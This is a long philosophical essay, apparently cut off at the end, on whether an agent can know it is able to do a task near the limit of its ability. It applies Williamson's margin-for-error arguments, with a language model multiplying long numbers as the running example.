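# Margins for error in judging one's own competence near the limit of one's ability

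## What it means to know that one can do something

People often have to say whether they can do a task before they try it. A climber, for example, judges whether she can reach the next hold. Language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, now have to do the same, as when one tells a user whether it can do a calculation. Psychologists measure how accurate people's judgments are, and computer scientists run similar tests on language models. Philosophers ask when a correct judgment of this kind is knowledge and when it is luck. Much of their discussion draws on Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher who has argued since the early 1990s that knowledge gained by imperfect means needs a margin for error.

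Suppose a language model working without a calculator almost always multiplies two four-digit whole numbers correctly, but has never done so with two fifteen-digit numbers. Before it tries to multiply two particular eight-digit numbers, someone asks whether it can. It may well say yes and be right. Whether it *knows* this is less clear, because eight digits is in the range where it goes from succeeding to failing.

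Real models behave roughly like this one. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the accuracy of large language models (LLMs) drops quickly as the numbers get longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which describes a test with products of one to fifteen digits, points to how the work grows. The carrying in addition grows in proportion to the number of digits, while the number of partial products in multiplication grows with its square, so multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 one-digit multiplications and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes only 16.

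The *success probability* of an agent at a task is the chance that it succeeds on one attempt under a stated protocol, which covers the tools, the time and the criterion for a pass. The *competence threshold* is the success probability, fixed in advance, at or above which the agent counts as able to do the task. Whether to set it at 0.6 or 0.95, for example, is a choice. Because ability is defined by a probability, a single attempt cannot prove or refute it. The *capability boundary* is the set of tasks at which the success probability crosses the threshold. A *competence judgment* is the agent's verdict, before the attempt, that it can or cannot do the task. The agent's *self-model* is whatever in it maps a task to a prediction of its own success. This need not resemble a conscious picture of oneself. In a climber it may be a feel for distances, and in a language model it may be only the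 computation that produces the word "yes".

### The same task under different rules

Suppose an agent computes some product correctly with probability 0.2 and the competence threshold is 0.5. The agent counts as unable. If the protocol instead treats five independent tries as a single attempt and requires only one to be right, the agent fails only when all five tries fail, which has probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. It then passes 67% of the time and counts as able, although nothing about the agent has changed. (With a threshold of 0.9, it would need eleven tries.) Requiring all five tries to be right has the opposite effect, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of single tries would pass only 59% of the time.

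The 67% figure assumes that someone can pick the right answer out of the five and that the tries are independent. Picking the right answer is easy for multiplication but harder for, say, a legal opinion. The tries may also not be independent. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* notes that small changes in the numbers can flip a model's answer from right to wrong even under deterministic decoding, where the same input always yields the same output. In that setting, the model's chance of solving any given product is either 1 or 0. A figure of "20% at eight digits" then means that the model always solves one in five eight-digit products and never solves the rest, so five tries at the same product give no better chance of success than one.

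The criterion for a pass matters as much as the number of tries. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) examined the errors of several small language models on 16,991 multiplication problems. In small models of the Qwen family, the wrong digits in the lower-order columns mostly had the right parity, such as one even digit in place of another. A test that required the exact product would fail all of these answers, but one that checked only whether the product was odd or even would probably pass many of them. The permitted tools matter too, since a calculator makes the fifteen-digit product easy. The claim "I can multiply eight-digit numbers" is therefore incomplete without the number of tries, the criterion for a pass and the permitted tools.

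### Sharp and gradual boundaries

A capability boundary may be *sharp*, with the probability of success dropping from near 1 to near 0 between adjacent tasks, or *gradual*. The table gives invented success probabilities for one model of each kind, with one attempt and with the best of five independent attempts.

| Digits in each number | Sharp, one attempt | Sharp, best of five | Gradual, one attempt | Gradual, best of five |
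|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the sharp model's boundary lies between seven and eight digits, whether it is judged on one attempt or on the best of five. The gradual model's boundary lies between five and six digits on one attempt and between eight and nine on the best of five. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 on a single attempt moves the gradual model's boundary just as far. So disputes about what a system "can" do are partly about which rule to use when the boundary is gradual, and much less so when it is sharp.

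An agent may put its chance of computing an eight-digit product at 0.5 either because it does not know where the limit of its ability lies or because each attempt is a matter of chance. Only the ignorance is a defect in its self-model. Suppose the limit is perfectly sharp and the agent has no idea on which side of it eight digits falls. Then one attempt would show which side, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts is still 0.5. Suppose instead that the agent knows its success probability is exactly 0.5. Then five independent attempts yield at least one success 97% of the time, and no amount of self-examination beforehand would tell it how the next attempt will go.

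A judgment of competence is about the agent's probability of success, not the outcome of the next attempt. If the threshold for being able is 0.9, an agent with a success probability of 0.95 is still able when it happens to fail. This makes a gradual boundary hard to locate, even for an outside observer with a full record of attempts. Telling 0.91 from 0.89 is slow, because estimating a probability near 0.9 with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 3,600 independent attempts.

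### Knowing roughly, and knowing by luck

Williamson's examples start with simpler quantities than ability. Mr Magoo, who has poor eyesight, looks out of his window at a tree that is 666 inches tall and wonders about its height. By looking, he learns that it is not 60 or 6,000 inches tall, but he does not learn that it is 666 inches rather than 665 or 667. If he settles on 666, he has merely guessed right. *Brute Ignorance* gives a similar case that goes back to Williamson's 1994 work. Aron glances at a theatre crowd and estimates that it contains 100 people. He may have missed some and counted others twice, so he does not know the exact number, but he does know that the crowd is larger than some numbers and smaller than others.

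This is *inexact knowledge*. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019) point out in *Inexact knowledge 2.0* that hearing how far away something is and remembering how long it lasted are also cases of it. They add that people can sometimes name exact claims that they do not know. The inexactness can have a definite size. In an example from *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection*, Ann looks from afar at an unmarked clock face when the hands point to 12:17. Her eyesight is accurate to within a minute, so she knows only that the time is 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18.

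These cases arise from a limit on telling neighbours apart. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, describes a long row of rods in which nobody can distinguish any rod from the next by eye, although the first and the last plainly differ in length. He recalls that his article "Inexact Knowledge" (1992) used limits of this kind to motivate a margin for error. The same pattern can be applied to multiplication problems arranged in order of difficulty, with the agent's self-model in place of the eye. Neighbouring problems seem equally manageable to the agent, although the first is easy and the last is hopeless. This application to abilities is a reconstruction; Williamson's own examples are trees, crowds and feelings of cold.

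*Epistemic safety* is the requirement that a belief which counts as knowledge could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates it with Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. A man correctly concludes that it is noon from a clock that broke exactly twelve hours earlier. He has good reason to trust clocks, but he is right only by luck and so does not know the time, because the same method would have given him a false belief a few minutes earlier or later. The same reasoning applies to the model with the sharp boundary if its self-model is too coarse to separate seven digits from eight, so that it answers "I can" to both. The answer is true at seven digits, but the same way of judging gives a false answer at eight. The true answer is therefore unsafe, and on this view the model has the ability without knowing that it does.

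Philosophers disagree about how strict the requirement is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson allows no false belief in any close case, while Duncan Pritchard, another defender of safety, tolerates a few if they are not among the very closest. Williamson also denies that anyone can say which cases are close without already relying on judgments about what the person knows. Anyone who wants to put a number on a margin therefore needs an independent measure of closeness, though philosophers may not need one.

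The *margin-for-error principle* is stronger than safety. It holds that one knows that a condition obtains only if the condition also obtains in all sufficiently similar cases, whatever one would believe in them. If the model dependably switched from "can" to "cannot" exactly between seven and eight digits, its verdict at seven would be safe but have no margin. Smithies, in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, identifies the assumption needed to get from safety to the margin-for-error principle, which is that confidence cannot differ much between close cases because the agent's powers of discrimination are limited. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, likewise derives the margin from safety and an empirical hypothesis about what kind of creatures human beings are. So whether an agent needs a margin depends in part on how finely its self-model discriminates, which experiments can measure.

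Two objections limit the principle in ways that matter for ability. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's argument for margins fails where the quantity in question is fixed across all the close cases. A trained language model computing one particular product looks like such a case, since its success probability there may not vary. One reply is that its training could easily have gone slightly differently. Another follows Pritchard's treatment of mathematical beliefs and also counts false beliefs about *neighbouring* propositions if the same method produces them. The seven-digit verdict above was unsafe in this broader sense, because the error lay in a verdict about a different task. For the second objection, *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* restricts the principle to what one learns from an inexact observation. If a truthful oracle tells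 Ann that the time is not between 12:00 and 12:16, she knows that it is not 12:16, although it is 12:17. An agent with a reliable record of its past successes may be in Ann's position, and then the coarseness of its self-model does not determine what it knows.

A margin also works only if errors cluster near the boundary. *Brute Ignorance* describes a class that meets 100 times in one of two rooms. Nora has the schedule, and an email tells her that it is wrong about exactly one day, but not which. No day is further from the error than any other, so she cannot lower her risk by leaving a margin. The same could be true of a model at lengths where it is right 99% of the time, if its failures depend on odd details of the operands. How far this is true of a real system is an empirical question, and the answer determines whether a margin measured in digits is of any use.

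A condition is *luminous* if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to know that it holds. Being in pain and feeling cold are the traditional candidates, but Williamson argues that even these are not luminous. Smithies calls a condition "transparent" if, whenever it does *not* hold, one is also in a position to know that. If ability were luminous, an agent that could do a task would always be in a position to know it, right up to the limit of its ability, and if ability were transparent, the agent would also always be in a position to know when it could not do a task.

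The question has two parts. The first is what an agent can know about its ability near the capability boundary. There may be a *borderline band*, a stretch of tasks around the boundary on which the self-model can reliably support neither "can" nor "cannot". The second, more practical part is how far inside the boundary a task must lie before "I can" is a reliable claim. Williamson remarks that a young child at the top of a cliff must be about three feet from the edge to be safe; being some positive distance away is not enough. A *safety margin* for a claim of ability is a similar distance, measured in tasks. It differs from epistemic safety, which is a property of beliefs.

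## The margin-for-error argument applied to ability

In *Cognitive homelessness* (1996), Williamson says philosophers are constantly tempted to believe in a realm that lies completely open to us, as Descartes believed his own mind did. His best-known argument against such a realm, in chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), uses the example of feeling cold. If someone can feel cold without being in a position to know it, someone can probably also have an ability without being in a position to know it.

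### From feeling cold to being able

A woman feels freezing when she wakes at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to whether she feels cold, so she knows that she feels cold whenever she is in a position to know it. Srinivasan divides the morning into one-millisecond steps. A six-hour morning has 21.6 million of them, and the woman notices no change from one to the next.

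A woman feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous, meaning that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. Suppose also that knowledge requires a margin for error, so that she knows she feels cold only if she still feels cold a millisecond later. She feels cold at dawn, so she knows it, and therefore she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating this step implies that she feels cold at noon, when she in fact feels hot. One of the two suppositions must be false. Williamson accepts the margin requirement, so he rejects luminosity.

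The argument needs a condition that lapses gradually, and ability is one. The following version for ability is a reconstruction. Take a series of tasks numbered from 0 to n, each slightly harder than the one before. For each task, imagine a case in which the agent faces that task and does all it can, short of attempting it, to work out whether it is able to do it. The argument has four assumptions:

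- *Access*: if the agent is able to do task i, it knows that it is.
- *Margin*: if the agent knows that it is able to do task i, it is able to do task i + 1.
- *Start*: the agent is able to do task 0.
- *End*: the agent is unable to do task n.

A contradiction follows:

1. The agent is able to do task 0 (Start).
2. It knows that it is able to do task 0 (line 1 and Access).
3. It is able to do task 1 (line 2 and Margin).
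4. It knows that it is able to do task 1 (line 3 and Access).
5. It is able to do task 2 (line 4 and Margin).
6. After n rounds of Access and Margin, it is able to do task n.
7. It is unable to do task n (End).

Start and End only describe the series, so either Access or Margin must be false. If Margin is true, ability is not luminous.

The cases differ in which task the agent faces, which helps answer Mahtani's objection. The agent's ability to do task 70 may not vary, but the agent could easily have faced task 71 instead.

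The cold morning also differs in that the woman cannot tell her feelings at neighbouring moments apart, whereas a language model can tell a seven-digit number from an eight-digit one by counting. The model may still not know which of the two it can multiply. Srinivasan similarly notes that someone may be able to tell the sound of French from that of German without always being in a position to know which she is hearing. So for Margin to hold, it is enough that the agent could easily give the same verdict on both tasks, even if they do not look alike.

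The judge and the agent can also be different people. 3:16am's *Why Williamson’s Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment* criticises assessment systems for assuming that whenever a candidate meets a standard, someone can know it. An examiner marking a script close to the pass mark is in the same position as an agent near the limit of their ability, and may be unable to know that the candidate meets the standard even when the candidate does.

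### How much the agent does not know

Suppose that task 70 is the hardest that the agent is able to do. If it knew that it was able to do task 70, then by Margin it would also be able to do task 71, but it is not. So the agent is able to do task 70 without knowing it. This argument requires Margin to hold only at the boundary, and it shows only a small gap in the agent's knowledge of its ability, one task in the whole series.

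To show that the agent is ignorant about a whole stretch of tasks, we have to specify the width of the margin. Applying the one-step version of Margin repeatedly does not help, because each application requires a premise about what the agent knows but yields only a conclusion about what it can do. Without Access, we cannot get from that conclusion to the next premise. Suppose instead that whenever the agent knows it can do a task, it can also do the next five. Then its knowledge stops at task 65, and it can do tasks 66 to 70 without knowing it. We cannot get the figure of five from philosophy, because it depends on the errors of the self-model and, if the self-model is learned, on how it learned.

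65 is an upper limit on what the agent can know it can do. A margin is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, and an agent that underrates itself may not believe that it can do task 50. The figures here are for an agent with no other obstacle to knowing what it can do.

Knowing that one knows requires two margins for error. The agent knows that it is able to do task 65 but not that it is able to do task 66, and it may be no better at sensing where its knowledge ends than where its ability ends. So suppose that it knows that it *knows* that it is able to do a task only if it also knows that it is able to do each of the next five. Since its knowledge ends at task 65, its knowledge that it knows ends at task 60. This too is a reconstruction, and the equal widths of the margins are an assumption. If the margin on knowledge were 2 and the margin on ability 5, its knowledge that it knows would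 end at task 63. Each further level of knowledge requires another margin, so with margins of 5 the agent can have at most fourteen levels of knowledge even about task 0.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge of inability. Suppose the agent knows it cannot do a task only if it also cannot do the five tasks just below it. The easiest task it cannot do is number 71, so task 76 is the first that it can know it cannot do, and task 81 is the first for which it can know that it knows this.

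| Tasks | Is the agent able? | Does it know whether it is able? | Does it know that it knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 61 to 65 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 66 to 70 | Yes | No | No |
| 71 to 75 | No | No | No |
| 76 to 80 | No | Yes | No |
| 81 and above | No | Yes | Yes |

The borderline band covers the ten tasks from 66 to 75, which is twice the margin. The margins on the two sides can differ. A self-model that often overestimates ability but seldom underestimates it needs a wide margin for "can" and only a narrow one for "cannot".

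The agent need not believe anything false about tasks in the band. Merlo, in *Privileged access without luminosity*, points out that Williamson's argument establishes ignorance, not error. When the woman feels too warm to judge that she is cold and too cold to judge that she is not, she may suspend judgment. Merlo also argues that people fail to know only their most specific mental conditions. Something similar may hold for abilities. Suppose the boundary at task 70 is for a competence threshold of 0.9, and the boundary for a threshold of 0.5 is at task 80. With a margin of 5, an agent facing task 68 does not know that its success probability is at least 0.9, but can know that the probability is at least 0.5.

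### Reasoning past one's own limit

KK is the principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. The double margin conflicts with KK, because at tasks 61 to 65 the agent knows without knowing that it knows. Williamson has a different argument against KK, which De Rizzo (2025) sets out step by step in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*. It concerns Mr Magoo and his 666-inch tree. Magoo has reflected on his eyesight, and he knows that if the tree were one inch taller than any given height, he would not know that it was not that height. He also knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall. By KK, he knows that he knows this. But if the tree were 2 inches tall, he would not know it, so he can deduce that the tree is not 2 inches tall. After another 664 rounds, he concludes that the tree is not 666 inches tall. He would then know this even though it is false.

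An agent could do the same with its own ability. Suppose its boundary is at task 70 and it knows the boundary is not at task 10. It also knows that if the boundary were at task 11, it would not know that it was not at task 10. If KK holds, it can conclude that the boundary is not at task 11. After sixty rounds of this reasoning, each of which looks sound, it falsely concludes that the boundary is not at task 70.

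One can block the reasoning by giving up KK, or by denying that people know everything they deduce from what they know. One can also question the premise about Magoo's knowledge of his own eyesight, which is a *reflective* margin principle because it concerns what he knows about his margin. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, object that Williamson confuses perceptual with non-perceptual knowledge. Magoo sees that the tree is not 1 inch tall, but what he knows about how good his eyesight is does not come from seeing it. On their account, KK and the margin-for-error principle can both be true, as long as one applies each to the right sort of knowledge.

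Their distinction seems right for some judgments of ability. A climber may feel that a hold is within her reach and know from years of climbing that this feeling is accurate to within a few centimetres. She knows this from experience rather than from a second, equally imprecise feeling, so there is no obvious reason why she should need a second margin of the same size. In the numerical example, an agent with separate evidence of this kind might know that it knows it can do some tasks above 60. If the agent can only use the same self-model to judge both its ability and what it knows, the second margin is harder to avoid.

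Not all critics of Williamson's reasoning defend KK. *Anti-luminosity* concludes that his argument about feeling cold fails, but still offers a counterexample to KK and a refutation of the claim that people always know *whether* they feel cold.

### Does the agent's belief outrun its ability?

Everything so far depends on Margin, which cannot be defended by requiring that whatever someone knows be true in all similar cases. Berker's *Luminosity Regained* gives the counterexample of someone who looks at a green leaf and knows that it is green, although it could easily have been brown or have already fallen. In those cases he would not believe that it was green, so his belief is safe. Deriving Margin from safety requires a reason to think that an agent that believes "I can" at the last task it can manage would, or easily could, also believe it at the next task.

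The simplest reason would be a rule that an agent that believes it can do one task always believes it can do the next. Berker objects that this rule is a sorites premise, like the claim that one hair cannot make the difference between being bald and not being bald. Under the rule, an agent that believes it can do task 0 would believe the same of every task up to task n, whereas real agents stop believing "I can" somewhere along the way. Srinivasan reports that Wong (2008) makes the same objection to the margin premise itself, which Wong derives from the claim that anyone who feels cold at one moment also feels cold at the next.

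This charge is weaker for ability than for feeling cold, because sorites arguments exploit vague words. Unlike "feels cold", "able" is no longer vague once someone sets the competence threshold at 0.9. There is then a hardest task that the agent can do, even if nobody can find it. But "believes" is still vague, so a defender of Margin still has to do without the faulty rule.

Srinivasan hypothesizes that a person who believes something in one situation is *disposed* to believe it in very similar ones. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it contains a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999, whether or not she ever forms that belief. Suppose an agent judges "I can" at task 70 and "I cannot" at task 71. If it has dispositions like these, there is a similar possible case in which it faces task 71 and judges "I can". That possible mistake makes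 its correct judgment at task 70 unsafe, even if the agent never actually believes anything false.

Berker replies that repeated use of such a claim still has the absurd consequence that someone could feel as hot as if she were at the centre of the sun and yet believe that she feels cold. Srinivasan answers that such a remote case would not affect what anyone knows in ordinary situations. For ability, the consequence is not absurd, because people sometimes believe they can do things that are far beyond them.

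The claim about dispositions could be false of some agents, such as a program that switches from "yes" to "no" by a fixed rule, exactly at its real boundary between seven and eight digits. But if the programmer merely guessed the cut-off, it could easily have been one digit higher, so "yes" at seven digits is still right by luck. If the cut-off came from thousands of test problems, the answer is much more plausibly knowledge.

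### Ability compared with pain

Berker's main objection is that Williamson overlooks a possible tie between a feeling and the belief that one has it. Perhaps, once someone has considered the matter as carefully as she can, she will not believe that she feels cold unless she does. Philosophers call such a tie *constitutive* if it is part of the nature of the feeling or the belief. If there is such a tie, the woman does not wrongly believe that she feels cold in any similar case. Her belief is then safe up to the last moment at which she feels cold, and Margin fails.

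Williamson replies by applying the safety requirement to degrees of confidence. On this version, someone lacks knowledge if there is a similar case in which she is almost as confident and is wrong. Berker answers with an imaginary unit of felt cold, the "freezon". The woman's feeling falls from +50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls in exact proportion from 1 to 0. If she feels cold only above 30 freezons, and believes that she feels cold only when her confidence exceeds 0.8, the belief ends exactly when the feeling does. Berker thinks it "daft" to call such a belief unreliable, but the confidence requirement implies that in her last cold moment she does not know that she feels cold.

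Srinivasan defends the requirement with the case of Henrietta, who watches a full glass drain. Henrietta believes that the glass is at least half empty exactly when it is, and she needs 80% confidence to believe something. But when the glass is 49% empty, she is already 79% confident that it is at least half empty. If she then had to make several independent decisions that depended on whether it was, she would probably act on a falsehood in some of them. Srinivasan concludes that when the glass first becomes half empty, Henrietta does not know that it is. I expect readers to differ about this, and neither example seems decisive.

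The dispute about confidence matters less for ability, because the connection Berker relies on is missing. He grants that Williamson's argument works for conditions in the outside world, such as the temperature outdoors being below a certain value. If someone's belief that it was below that value ended exactly when the temperature reached it, this would be a "fortuitous accident". People sense temperature inexactly, so there must be similar situations in which the belief continues after it has become false.

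An ability is much more like the temperature outdoors than like a pain. Whether a climber can reach a hold depends on the length of her arms and the distance to the hold, and whether a model's answer is the correct product depends on arithmetic. Some of what matters is inside the agent, but people can also be wrong about what is inside them, such as the state of their liver. Some philosophers claim that acting is specially tied to knowing what one is doing, but that claim concerns an action under way, not an ability judged beforehand. The constitutive reply is therefore much weaker for ability than for pain, and Berker's own concession is the best evidence for this.

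The reply may be stronger for beliefs about one's own beliefs. De Rizzo draws on several theories of self-knowledge on which a person could not easily have a belief without believing that they have it, or the reverse. On one of these theories, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. De Rizzo also cites experiments in which performance on visual discrimination tasks correlates with how well people monitor that performance, but concedes that this evidence is only indirect. If this view is right, an agent facing task 70 may know that it believes it can do the task without knowing that it can, so "I think I can" would be much safer to say than "I can".

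### Evidence, justification and knowledge

Smithies defends transparency in another way, by distinguishing two kinds of position to know something. In an *epistemic* position, one meets all the conditions that concern one's evidence. In a *doxastic* position, one also has the capacity to use that evidence. Suppose someone's visual experience represents the exact shade red-48, but she is no better than chance at judging whether the shade is red-48 or red-49. According to Smithies, her evidence settles which shade it is, but she cannot use that evidence. Similarly, what the woman would believe may be very similar at two neighbouring moments of the cold morning, even though her evidence differs sharply. Williamson's argument may then show that she is not always in a doxastic position to know that she feels cold, but it does not show that her evidence is lacking.

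This defence relies on the experience itself being the evidence, but an agent's success probability is not part of its evidence in that way. At tasks 70 and 71 the agent has similar past attempts to go on and a similar sense of difficulty, so its evidence is nearly the same, and the problem is not just that it treats different evidence alike. Smithies himself denies that even seeing that something is so is transparent, because seeing depends on causes that one is not always in a position to check, and the same is true of ability. His distinction does fit an agent that has a detailed record of its past successes but fails to use it. That agent could narrow its margin by using the record better, whereas an agent without a record would first have to get more evidence.

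An agent may also need less than knowledge. Berker calls a condition "lustrous" if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to believe *with justification* that it holds. People can be justified in believing something false, so justified belief cannot in general require safety from error. An agent might be justified in judging "I can" at task 70, and equally justified at task 71, where it is wrong. Smithies argues that justification has limits too, since an extended version of Williamson's argument suggests that agents with limited powers of discrimination cannot, for any condition, always form a justified belief both that it holds when it does and that it does not when it does not. So justification would not let the agent sort every task correctly into "can" and "cannot" either, but it would make "I can" a reasonable claim inside the band, which may be enough when failure does little harm.

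### When confidence raises the chance of success

Believing that one can do something sometimes helps one do it. A climber who doubts that she can make a jump may hesitate and fall short, when with more confidence she would have made it. Srinivasan concedes that if feeling cold were nothing more than believing that one feels cold, examples such as Henrietta's glass would be irrelevant. The climber's confidence is only one cause of her success, so belief and fact are less closely connected in her case, but the connection could still affect the margin for error.

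Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can do every task up to number 76 if it believes it can, but only those up to 66 if it doubts it. On tasks 67 to 76, whichever it believes turns out to be true. Confidence raises the limit of the agent's ability by ten tasks, and the margin for error moves up with that limit. If the margin is five tasks, the confident agent can know that it is able to do tasks up to 71. For tasks 67 to 71, it would then know that it has an ability that it has only because it believes it does. It is also able to do tasks 72 to 76 but does not know this, because equal confidence at task 77 would be misplaced.

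In the odder mirror case, the doubting agent cannot do any task from 67 upwards while its doubt stays constant, and it can know this about each task from 72 upwards. At task 74, it may therefore know that it cannot do something it could do if it believed it could. This knowledge is genuine, but acting on it would be a mistake if the agent could become confident instead.

It is also unclear how the confident agent could reasonably arrive at its belief. Before it forms a belief about task 70, its evidence may be that it will be able to do the task if and only if it believes it can. That evidence favours neither answer, so something else, such as habit, encouragement or temperament, has to determine what it believes.

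Confidence would remove the margin altogether only if it were enough for success at every task. A confident agent could then do every task, so End would be false and the argument could not start. A climber's confidence may help her jump a little farther, but some gaps are too wide for her however confident she is, and she still needs a margin below that width.

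## The dispute over whether agents must know what they are doing

The *Practical Knowledge Principle* is the claim that whoever does something intentionally knows that they are doing it. It generalises an example from *Intention*, G. E. M. Anscombe's 1950s book, which shaped the modern philosophy of action. If a man were asked why he was sawing a plank, it would be odd for him to reply that he did not know he was sawing one. Piñeros Glasscock's *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, published in *Mind* in 2020, attacks the principle by adapting Williamson's argument about feeling cold. This is the closest published argument to the one about ability. One would expect agents to know what they are doing because they are directing it, whereas someone who only predicts whether they could do a task lacks that advantage.

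### Mopping with dirty water

Many philosophers had already rejected the principle because of an example from Donald Davidson. A man writes heavily on a page to make ten legible carbon copies, and doubts that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if the man is succeeding, he is making the copies intentionally without knowing it. Michael Thompson answers that someone making copies can normally check the result and try again, so he knows all along that he is making ten copies, even if his first try fails. Thompson thinks a man with only one chance is more like someone buying a lottery ticket. Intuitions conflict about the one-chance version, so Piñeros Glasscock looks for an argument that does not depend on them.

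In Piñeros Glasscock's example, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from the river Acheron. The water is clean at noon but slowly gets dirtier, and by midnight it is filthier than the floors. Sisyphus is a skilled mopper and concentrates on what he is doing throughout. He knows at noon that he is cleaning the floors, and he knows at midnight that he is making them dirtier. In between, he cannot detect any difference from one millisecond to the next in whether he is cleaning them. Piñeros Glasscock therefore adopts a margin principle that if Sisyphus knows at one moment that he is cleaning the floors, he is still cleaning them at the next.

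A contradiction follows. The steps below include the word "intentionally" throughout, as in the restatement by Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*:

1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. He knows that he is intentionally cleaning them (line 1 and the Practical Knowledge Principle).
3. A millisecond later, he is still intentionally cleaning them (line 2 and the margin principle).
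4. He knows this too (line 3 and the Practical Knowledge Principle).
5. After about 43 million rounds, he is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight, which is false.

The Practical Knowledge Principle has the role here that Access had in the argument about ability, and Piñeros Glasscock rejects it.

Some defenders of the principle stress that people can be doing something that they never finish. A pedestrian is crossing the road even if a truck stops her halfway. Likewise, Sisyphus may still be cleaning at midnight, though without success. Piñeros Glasscock replies that someone in a desert, many kilometres from the nearest road, cannot be crossing a road, whatever they intend. Cleaning similarly requires water that cleans. This requirement also blocks Berker's constitutive reply about feeling cold, since believing that one is cleaning does not change the water.

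Anscombe thought that agents have a special kind of knowledge of their own actions, which she called practical knowledge. She described it as "the cause of what it understands", because the agent's intention brings about what the agent knows. In her example, a man directs the construction of a building that he cannot see and gets no reports about. He knows what is happening because he gave the orders. Piñeros Glasscock changes the example so that one worker, an electrician, carries out every order perfectly while all the others ignore or botch theirs. When the director gives orders to the electrician, he believes truly that the work is going ahead. But he would believe the same about any of the other workers and be wrong, so he does not know. He does not learn whether his workers are competent by giving them orders, just as Sisyphus does not learn the state of the water by mopping.

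Weaker principles face similar arguments. Davidson held that an agent must know what they are doing under at least one description. Piñeros Glasscock imagines a blindfolded person who keeps trying to move a finger while a drug slowly paralyses it. At some point she is moving it without knowing that she is, and there is hardly a more basic description under which she could know what she is doing. *Action and Luminosity* (2018), an early version of his argument on the American Philosophical Association's blog, extends it to intentions. In its example, someone who intends at noon to go to a party at nine loses his resolve so gradually that he cannot tell when the intention has gone.

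In *Comment on “Action and Luminosity”*, a reply to that early version on the Blog of the APA, Antonia Peacocke suggests that anyone who believes they are trying to do something really is trying. Piñeros Glasscock answers that a man may believe he was trying to help a friend and later discover, perhaps in psychoanalysis, that he was trying to hurt him. He concedes, though, that his argument is weaker when applied to trying than it is against the original principle.

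He still thinks that action and knowledge are closely linked, much as perception and knowledge are. Someone who looks at the only real barn in a field of fakes sees a barn without knowing that it is one. Even so, the function of perception may be to give us knowledge, and the function of the will may be to give us practical knowledge. On this account, acting with knowledge is the central case, and acting without it happens in unfavourable circumstances. This would be hard to extend to abilities in general. A climber's long arms help her reach a hold, but their function is not to give her knowledge of how far she can reach.

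### Knowing a little less

Beddor and Pavese accept the margin principle and agree that the Practical Knowledge Principle is false. They replace it with a weaker *Epistemic Condition*, on which anyone who does something intentionally knows that they are doing it, and knows this because they know how to do it. They need not know that they are doing it *intentionally*. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors, so he knows that he is cleaning them, and by the margin principle he is still cleaning them a millisecond later. The argument can go no further, because it has not shown that he is still cleaning them intentionally, and the Epistemic Condition applies only to intentional actions.

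So they give up the premise that takes us from line 1 to line 2, and what remains of it is too weak to start a second round of the argument. They accept the curious consequence that there is a last moment at which Sisyphus cleans the floors intentionally. Just after it, he is still cleaning them but no longer knows it, and so no longer does it intentionally, even though his aim and his way of mopping may not have changed.

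The escape depends on the possibility of cleaning without cleaning intentionally. Anscombe claimed that some actions, such as greeting, can only be intentional. Beddor and Pavese imagine Diogenes greeting the dead as they arrive in the Underworld, one a minute, more and more feebly until he fails to greet the last arrival at midnight. If every greeting is intentional, each step of the argument leads to the next, and the contradiction returns. They therefore deny that any action has to be intentional. In one example, a taxi driver tricks a visitor into thinking the local greeting is a left-handed wave, which is in fact an insult. The visitor mixes up his hands, waves with the right, and so greets his acquaintance by luck. Piñeros Glasscock has since replied in *Are We Agentially Luminous?*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Mind*, that his argument never needed actions that can only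 be intentional and can start from a weaker premise.

A similar change avoids the contradiction for ability, though this version is a reconstruction. It replaces Access with the weaker principle that if an agent's success probability at a task is at least 0.9, the agent knows that the probability is at least 0.5. If knowing this requires the probability to be at least 0.5 at the next task too, then the next task has a probability of at least 0.5, but applying the principle again would require 0.9. So no contradiction arises when the boundary is gradual, and the agent may know the weaker claim where it cannot know the stronger one, as in the earlier example of task 68.

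The weaker principle does not help the multiplying model with the sharp boundary. Its success probability is 0.99 at seven digits and 0.01 at eight, so any task it can do at least half the time, it can also do 99% of the time. Claiming a lower success probability therefore makes the claim easier to know when the boundary is gradual, but not when it is sharp.

### Control without knowledge

Beddor and Pavese want to keep a link between intentional action and knowledge because they think it explains why lucky successes are not intentional. Someone who stops a nuclear reactor from exploding by typing ten random digits does not enter the correct code intentionally. Similarly, Artemis does not intentionally shoot a deer when she aims at a papier-mâché deer and hits a real one that happens to be standing behind it. They say that both agents lack control, and that controlling an action requires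 knowing that one is doing it.

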